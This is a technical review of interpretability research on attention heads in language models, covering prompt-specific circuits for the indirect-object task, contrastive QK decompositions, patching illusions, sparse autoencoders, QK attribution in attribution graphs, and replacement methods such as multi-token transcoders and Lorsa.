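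In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over many. Their method, ACC++, treats every combination of an earlier component and a direction in the QK matrix as a possible signal. It estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, then removes the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit. For IOI, the average circuit had 85 nodes in GPT-2 small and 87 in Gemma-2 2B, down from 205 and 688 with the 2025 method.

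The circuits clustered differently across models. In GPT-2 small, they split cleanly by which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they formed smaller groups based on the template's wording.

Name mover 9.9 appears in both GPT-2 clusters but receives different signals in each. When the prompt mentions Jack and Kelly and then says that Jack gave something away, four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an AI model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes first, the descriptions of the signals are vaguer, such as words in parallel structures.

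Franco and colleagues interpret these as different mechanisms, but some of the difference may come from one mechanism taking opposite values. The signals reaching head 9.9 at the final token have a negative cosine similarity, so they point partly in opposite directions, and Merullo and colleagues found that opposite values along one direction select different names.

The descriptions are also uncertain. An AI judge tested each description by checking whether it fit text that strongly activated the signal better than it fit random text. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a usable description, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method can't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

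The researchers also compared IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese using mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits reused many of the same components, but often with different signals. The circuits grouped first by template and then by language, and Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others did. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

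### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

The previous methods start with a head's attention and then try to interpret the signals behind it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property they expect a head to use. They pair each query, q, with a key that matches it on that property, k⁺, and a key that does not, k⁻, while holding other properties constant as far as possible. They then calculate

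    ΔC = average of q(k⁺)ᵀ − average of q(k⁻)ᵀ

Whatever the two averages share cancels out. The singular value decomposition of ΔC shows how many dimensions the property occupies and which directions encode it in the queries and keys.

The researchers first trained a single toy head to find items by two properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, it compressed the properties into overlapping directions. This superposition within one head, rather than across several, made the results harder to interpret.

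Some heads in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct answer questions such as which box the jam is in. Each test prompt listed nine objects and their boxes. The heads used the object's place in the list, which took up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took up nine or ten. Swapping either kind of information between two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Both kinds of information therefore contribute to the choice of box, as position and token signals do to the choice in IOI.

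Some heads in the same model pick out items of a requested category, such as fruit. Each category took up just one dimension. Swapping a five-dimensional category subspace redirected only part of the attention, so these heads must also use information that the method missed. The method can find only properties that researchers think to test.

### When patching a subspace misleads

Most of these studies confirm their results by changing part of a head's output or input. Makelov, Lange and colleagues warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that such changes can activate a route the model doesn't normally use.

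Suppose a head's output has two coordinates, and later components use only the second. The first coordinate is 1 when the subject is named first and −1 when the subject is named second. The second coordinate is 0 on every prompt. Replacing the whole output (1, 0) with (−1, 0) therefore has no effect on the model's answer.

Suppose a researcher patches only the diagonal direction, which combines both coordinates equally. Along the diagonal, the original output is (½, ½) and the replacement is (−½, −½), so swapping them changes the full output from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second coordinate now has a value it never normally takes, and the model's answer may change. The researcher could conclude that the diagonal carries the order of the names, although the model doesn't use it for that. Patching only the second coordinate, which later components read, would reveal the mistake, because that coordinate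 is 0 in both runs and the patch would change nothing.

Merullo and colleagues responded to this concern by patching their S-inhibition directions between closely matched IOI prompts. This reduced the logit difference by 97.5% on average and changed the model's answer to the other name 35% of the time. The corresponding figures were 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimized for the task, and −8% and 0% for a baseline. The directions therefore have a strong effect, but the objection is about whether that effect follows the model's normal route. The objection is weaker because Merullo and colleagues found the directions from the weights instead of searching for those with the largest effect.

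In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that researchers would consider sound. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

The risk also depends on where a direction comes from. Franco and Crovella take theirs from the QK matrix of the head that reads the signal, so every part of a direction can affect that head's attention scores. This rules out the two-coordinate example for those scores. But changing the signal in the residual stream can also affect other components that read the same direction. In some experiments, Franco and Crovella avoided this by changing the signal only at the input to the head they were studying.

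## Rewriting head circuits in terms of features

Merullo and colleagues decomposed the weights of individual heads to find directions that carry the position signal. Researchers can also decompose the activations of a whole attention layer, without assuming that each direction belongs to one head.

### Training an autoencoder on a layer's heads

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for every attention layer of GPT-2 small. The researchers joined the results of a layer's 12 heads, before multiplication by W_O, into a vector z of 768 numbers and trained the SAE to reproduce it:

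    f_i = ReLU(w_i · z + c_i)
    z = b + Σ_i f_i d_i + error

Feature i has an activation f_i, which measures how strongly it is present, and a direction d_i of length 1. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so a feature can be completely absent. Training adjusts the vectors w_i, d_i and b and the constants c_i to minimize

    ‖error‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a larger error.

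Nothing in this objective ties a feature to one head. But because z is a joined list, each d_i divides into 12 slices of 64 numbers, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

    share of head k in feature i = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖

Suppose two slices have lengths 0.96 and 0.28 and the rest are zero. The first head's share is 0.96 / 1.24, or 77%, and the second's is 23%. These shares come from the SAE's weights, so they are the same on every prompt. To see which heads activate a feature on a particular prompt, the researchers split its input instead, with z_k as head k's part of z:

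    w_i · z = w_i,1 · z_1 + w_i,2 · z_2 + … + w_i,12 · z_12

If we treat the attention weights as given, the same sum also divides by source token.

On average, 3 to 21 features were active on each token, depending on the layer. To test the reconstructions, the researchers substituted them for the layers' original outputs and measured the model's loss. On a scale where 0% is the loss with the layer's output set to zero and 100% is the original loss, the reconstructions scored 76% to 99%. This scale can make reconstructions look better than they are, because zeroing a whole layer can do a lot of damage. The researchers also inspected 30 random features from each layer and judged 80% interpretable overall, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4.

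### What the features show about individual heads

The estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic comes from the weight-based shares. For each of the 144 heads, the researchers looked at the ten features in which the head had the largest share. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads.

Head 10.2, a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, had features for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses. They checked this one head without using the SAE, by ablating each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

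The 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten of head 5.10's features track the topic of the text, but the researchers counted the head as polysemantic because the topics were unrelated. They acknowledge that one could also call it a general context head.

The features also suggested why GPT-2 small has several induction heads that seem redundant. Many features of head 5.1 were active only when at least two tokens in a row had appeared before, as in completing "A B C … A B" with C. The researchers confirmed this on random tokens. Head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the token induction would predict after a one-token match, but more than 0.7 after longer matches. Head 5.5 already gave about 0.7 after a one-token match. When the researchers replaced the earlier of two matching tokens in ordinary text with a random one, head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05,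 while head 5.5 still gave 0.43.

This difference fits the circuits that other researchers had traced. In the Mary-and-John sentence, only one token, "John", repeats, and the IOI circuit includes head 5.5 but not 5.1. In "from the year 1732 to the year 17", three tokens in a row repeat, and the year-comparison circuit includes both heads.

### The position signal and the word "and"

Wang and colleagues had shown that the position signal doesn't encode absolute position, but they hadn't shown what it does encode. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* investigates this question in layers 5 and 6, which contain the circuit's induction heads. The researchers rewrote layer 5's attention output at S2 as features plus an error term, then set each feature to zero in turn. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit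 difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had little effect. Path patching from the features to the S-inhibition heads' values identified the same three.

All three features respond to repeated tokens and come mainly from head 5.5. Two mattered when the subject came first, as in "John and Mary went", and respond to a token whose earlier copy came before "and". The third mattered when the subject came second, and responds to a token whose earlier copy followed "and". The head's attention pattern would not show this difference, because the head attends to the token after the first "John" in both cases. The researchers found similar features in layers 3 and 6.

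They therefore proposed that the signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on, and tested this without the SAE. They wrote prompts that kept the repeated name on the same side of "and" but used different names, added a sentence at the start and inserted text between the two mentions of the subject. They copied the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 from these prompts into the original run. This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting those outputs to zero gives 0%. The inserted text changes the distance from S2 back to S1, so the signal can't consist mainly of that distance, which is what Wang and colleagues had expected.

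A signal that meant "the first name in the sentence" would also have survived those changes. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which they changed only "and" to "alongside", leaving the names and their order intact. This preserved 43%. Five other replacements preserved between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus").

These results are strong evidence that the word "and" matters, but the researchers go too far in suggesting that it alone determines the signal, because part of the logit difference survived every replacement. The layer 3 feature also responds to "or", and the features may respond to other linking words too. There could also be a weaker signal based on order. Setting the outputs to zero removes whatever these layers write on every prompt, so some of the preserved score may be unrelated to position.

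The same features help explain how the signal steers the name movers. The researchers followed one path, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9. If a is layer 5's attention output at S2 and x_j is the stream at the second name, the path's contribution to the attention score is proportional to

    (W_OV⁸·⁶ a)ᵀ W_QK⁹·⁹ x_j

They replaced both a and x_j with sums of features plus error terms, then multiplied out the product. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 prompts, while all the terms involving an error explained about 15%. The eight pairs lower the second name's score when that name is "John" and raise it when the name is "Mary".

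### Where the autoencoders failed

This analysis covers only the middle of the circuit. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output at a time with its SAE reconstruction. Replacing any of layers 1 to 6 preserved the logit difference, while replacing layer 0, 7 or 8 lowered it noticeably. Replacing any of layers 9 to 11 raised it but also changed the model's output distribution considerably, so the higher logit difference was not an improvement. The researchers suspect that the SAEs for these last layers miss features of the negative name movers.

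They therefore could not trace a feature-level IOI circuit from end to end. One possible reason is that the middle layers use general features, such as "this token is a repeat", while the late layers need a separate feature for each name. A feature for one name is rarely active in ordinary text, so an SAE has few chances to learn it.

### Features built from known labels

An SAE might fail because the activations don't break down into simple features, or because training didn't find them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, separated these possibilities by constructing features for the IOI task directly. They labelled each prompt with its indirect object, its subject and the order of the two names. The feature for a label is the average activation on prompts with that label, minus the average over all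 prompts:

    u(IO = Mary) = average activation when IO is Mary − overall average

An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three features, one for each label. To change the indirect object from Mary to Anna, a researcher subtracts u(IO = Mary) and adds u(IO = Anna).

Makelov and colleagues judged such edits by comparing them with a second intervention, which replaced the activations with those from a prompt that had the other name or order. The two interventions led to the same predicted token more than 80% of the time in every part of the circuit they tested. For edits to the subject's name, this agreement is weak evidence because the unedited model often made the same prediction. The other edits show that simple features can describe the heads' activations on this task.

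SAEs did worse. Those trained only on IOI prompts could be used to edit the order of the names, but this required changing more features, and they allowed only slight edits to the indirect object. With SAEs trained on general web text, an edit often had to change 32 or more features to have a detectable effect. These SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on IOI prompts with feature directions fixed at random values.

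Makelov and colleagues identified two ways in which the training goes wrong:

- **Occlusion.** The queries of name mover 10.0 contain both names, but the SAEs found features for many indirect objects and few subjects. The indirect object's features are slightly larger. When the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found more subject features.
- **Over-splitting.** The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs often divided it among ten or more features with no clear meaning.

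The comparison gives the labelled features an advantage, because the researchers already knew which three properties to use and had not tuned the SAEs extensively. Labelling can't reveal a property that nobody thought of. In the researchers' templates, "and" always joins the two names, so the feature for name order would look the same whether the model tracks the order of the names or which side of "and" each name is on.

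### A feature that predicted failures without causing them

A feature's label can be clear but misleading. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for SAE features that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures from its successes on 300 IOI prompts. The strongest was a layer 8 feature labelled "cryptographic keys", which was on average 56 times as active on failures as on successes. It responded to the 45 prompts in which the subject gives someone "the keys". The model failed 42 of these prompts but only 19 of the other 255.

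With the feature removed, the model answered two of the 45 prompts correctly instead of three, which doesn't support the conclusion that the feature interferes with the circuit. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with four other random seeds, a different feature ranked first each time, although the effect of "the keys" remained. The raw residual stream predicted failures as well as the 100 best features did.

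These controls are convincing, but the failures may have little to do with choosing between names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as right only if the model's next word was the indirect object's name, so continuing "gave the keys to" with "the" would count as a failure. Makelov and colleagues found that, on their prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one about 99% of the time but predicted it as the next token only 91% of the time.

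### Circuits with features as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used features instead of heads or neurons as the nodes of a circuit. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. They estimated each feature's effect with integrated gradients, kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold, and scored the edges between them similarly. Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct stays in the graph as an error node, so the graph accounts for the model's whole computation.

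On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because one error node can represent a vector of unexplained activity. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuit the researchers interpreted in most detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

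Features did prove useful for changing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then looked through the circuit and removed features that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Removing whole heads would be cruder if those heads also carry information about professions.

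### What frozen attention leaves out

In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on one prompt. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that their features can replace the layer's neurons. A graph's nodes are the features active on the prompt, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another.

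To make these contributions add up, the researchers freeze every attention pattern at its value on the prompt, as Elhage and colleagues did in their thought experiment. With the patterns frozen, the graph can't show why a head attended to one token instead of another. Each edge also sums the contributions from all the routes through different heads.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the feature for "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". This shows that the model copied the name, but not how it found it. An equivalent graph for the IOI task would show "Mary" passing to the output but omit the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries.

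### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by applying SAEs to the residual stream where a head reads it. Suppose the SAE writes the stream at position i as

    x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) v_a + b + e_i

where f_a(i) is the activation of feature a, v_a is its direction, b is a constant and e_i is the error. Substituting this sum at both positions in the attention score, x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, gives

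    score(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_c f_a(i) f_c(j) (v_aᵀ W_QK v_c) + terms with b or e

Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the query position with one at the key position. The term is large when both features are active and the head's QK circuit matches their directions. This method, called QK attribution, sorts the terms by size to show which feature pairs contributed most to the score.

Suppose, for example, that a query feature is active at 2 on the second "Aunt", and that on "Sally" a "name" feature is active at 3 and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at 1. If the QK circuit gives the two feature pairs weights of 0.5 and 2, they contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, for a score of 7. If the text also mentions a neighbour, Bob, and only the "name" feature is active on his name, again at 3, then "Bob" scores 3. The "name" feature adds the same amount to both scores, so only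 the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature explains why the head attends more to "Sally".

QK attribution explains a single attention score, but an attention weight depends on how that score compares with the scores at every other position. Researchers can calculate the terms for those positions too, but they have to look for the important differences by hand. In models that use rotary position embeddings, the matrix between query and key changes with the distance between the tokens, so the formula needs adjusting.

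### Connecting the scores to the graph

A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. Information can travel from one feature to another several layers later through many combinations of heads. Across five layers of GPT-2 small, a route can use one of 12 heads or none in each layer, which gives 13⁵ (about 370,000) combinations.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features at every layer of the residual stream and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge can then pass through several heads in one layer, but never through a chain of heads. If the source feature s is at position p and the target feature t is at position q, the contribution of head h to the edge, its head loading, is

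    loading_h = f_s(p) f_t(q) (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) A^h_qp

The loading is large if both features are active, the head's OV circuit turns the source direction into the target direction, and the head attends from q to p. The loadings identify the heads that matter for an edge, and QK attribution then shows why each head attended from q to p. The drawback is that contributions passing through MLP layers, which are linear with transcoders, are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

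### How the model finds "Sally"

In the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found the two stages of induction. At the first "Sally", a set of heads attends back to "Aunt". The main query features represent first names, and the main key features represent titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads add information at the "Sally" position that marks it as the name of an aunt.

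At the second "Aunt", later heads match on both names in general and names of aunts and uncles, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. This is the same key composition as in Elhage and colleagues' small models, except that the heads match on the kind of name as well as the previous token.

To test this, the researchers chose the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads, and scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They changed only the input to these heads' keys, so "Sally" was still available to copy. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

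Other heads partly compensated, as in the self-repair experiments. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They think later heads begin to attend to "Sally" when the original ones stop, but have not studied this in detail.

One head can match on several things at once. When a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query features for "Mary" match key features for "the token after Mary", and query features for an aunt's name separately match key features for an aunt's name. The cross terms between these two kinds of feature are weak, so the match needs at least two independent dimensions.

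### How the model selects an answer

Kamath and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". The original attribution graph had an edge from "B" in the question to "B" in the answer, but it again left out how the model chose that option.

The heads with high loadings on this edge respond to a "correct answer" feature at the key position. Part of their attention score comes from a constant on the query side, so they tend to attend to correct answers in any text. This tendency is stronger when a query feature signals that a multiple-choice answer is due. Lieberum and colleagues earlier described the correct letter heads in Chinchilla in terms of list position and particular letters rather than correctness.

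To test the mechanism, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. In two variants, they also added it to the tokens of option A or option C. These interventions changed the model's answer, which supports the feature's proposed role. It is less clear how the model decides that 1945 is correct. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war contribute, but error nodes hide most of what reaches these features from other tokens.

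### Rhymes and relevant content

Luger and colleagues examined the multiple-choice head on general text and found that it has a broader role. HeadVis, their tool for browsing heads, shows the examples where a head is most active and calculates QK attributions for any pair of tokens.

They first used it on induction heads that match things other than identical tokens. In one poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as it would in ordinary induction, so the head is flexible only in what it matches. Other heads in the same model match words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. Olsson and colleagues had seen heads like these in 2022, but attention patterns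 alone couldn't show which property the heads were matching.

The answer-selection head was harder to describe. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions, and principal component analysis of its queries, keys and outputs showed one continuous cloud instead of the separate clusters seen in the line-width head. In the examples the researchers examined, the key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. These included naming the next speaker in a dialogue and classifying sentiment.

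Different features were active in each case, so the head might still have been doing several jobs. Luger and colleagues therefore looked for features that the head's key weights map close to "correct answer". The closest ones also marked various kinds of relevant content, even though these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. When they ran the equivalent test on the line-width head's behaviour with years, they found only other features about years.

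Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function, which helps the model repeat earlier content. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

### Replacements for the attention layer

QK attribution still divides the work of attention among the model's original heads. Other methods try to replace the heads with smaller units that each do one thing. The three main ones handle attention patterns differently:

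| Method | Source of the attention patterns | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | None, because it reads the heads' finished output | Why information moved, and from where |
| Multi-token transcoder | A fixed mix of the original heads' patterns for each feature | Why those heads attended where they did |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention | New QK circuits, each shared by a group of units | How to interpret a QK circuit that many units share |

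In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried attention-output SAEs in attribution graphs and found them less helpful than expected. The features were often easy to guess from a graph that left them out. The heads that produce a feature also vary from prompt to prompt, and the feature is visible only at the position where the heads write.

A multi-token transcoder addresses both problems. It detects a feature at the source position, moves it using its own weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns, and writes a fixed direction at the destination. Jermyn and colleagues trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, and features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads.

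When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence that the model spreads functions over several heads. The evidence is indirect, because a mix of heads could describe a layer more compactly without being the unit the model uses. They also found that one SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same overall error. Some features may therefore span layers, which a method that replaces one layer at a time would miss.

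Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, also learns where to attend. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues replaced each 12-head layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small heads, trained to reproduce the original layer's output. Each small head reads one direction and writes one, and only 64 heads are active on any token.

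About a quarter of the new heads corresponded to more than one original head. For example, one that predicts "you" by induction was split almost evenly between original heads 5.0 and 5.7. In Llama-3.1-8B, three of the new heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three. When an AI model scored how well it could explain the units, Lorsa beat SAEs in 6 of 24 comparisons, lost in 3 and tied in 15.

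He and colleagues wanted the QK circuits to be simple too, but performance dropped sharply when they reduced the circuits' size. They kept 64 dimensions for each circuit and had groups of 64 new heads share one circuit. Most of the new heads were also never active. Early attempts to find new heads linked by query or key composition failed. This is a serious gap because the IOI circuit depends on such links.

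All three methods give each feature a single output direction. This separates a polysemantic head's unrelated functions, but it also splits up related ones. In a two-layer model, an attention-output SAE had 586 features that came mainly from one induction head, and at least 450 of them each behaved like induction for a particular next token, such as "board". Luger and colleagues argue that a single unit able to copy any token might describe this behaviour better.

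### What still depends on heads

Analyzing features has improved the account of what heads write. For example, head 5.5 sends different information depending on whether a name came before or after "and", although its attention pattern looks the same in both cases. But sometimes the important difference is in which heads carry the features.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when Kamath and colleagues asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when they asked whether a banana is red. They expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. In both graphs, similar features at "banana" fed into the features behind the answer, and those inputs did not explain why the answers differed.

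The difference was in two sets of attention heads. One set attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit and outputs a signal that the property is plausible, while the other attends when they don't fit and outputs a signal that the statement is wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so they seem to detect agreement in more than one subject.

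A head can also create a relation between features that couldn't be predicted from a list of the features at each position. Luger and colleagues found this in the head that had attended from "Ivory Coast" to a token carrying information about Zambia. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended to the foreign city more than to any of its own. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights transform them, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for foreign ones.

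Breaking such QK circuits into simple parts has proved difficult. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of one-dimensional query and key features. About 1,000 induction pairs accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features the team allowed, and the method couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately with only a few active pairs. Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions of attention can't be reduced to one-dimensional parts. The answer-selection head may perform one of these functions, in which case splitting it further would make it harder to understand.
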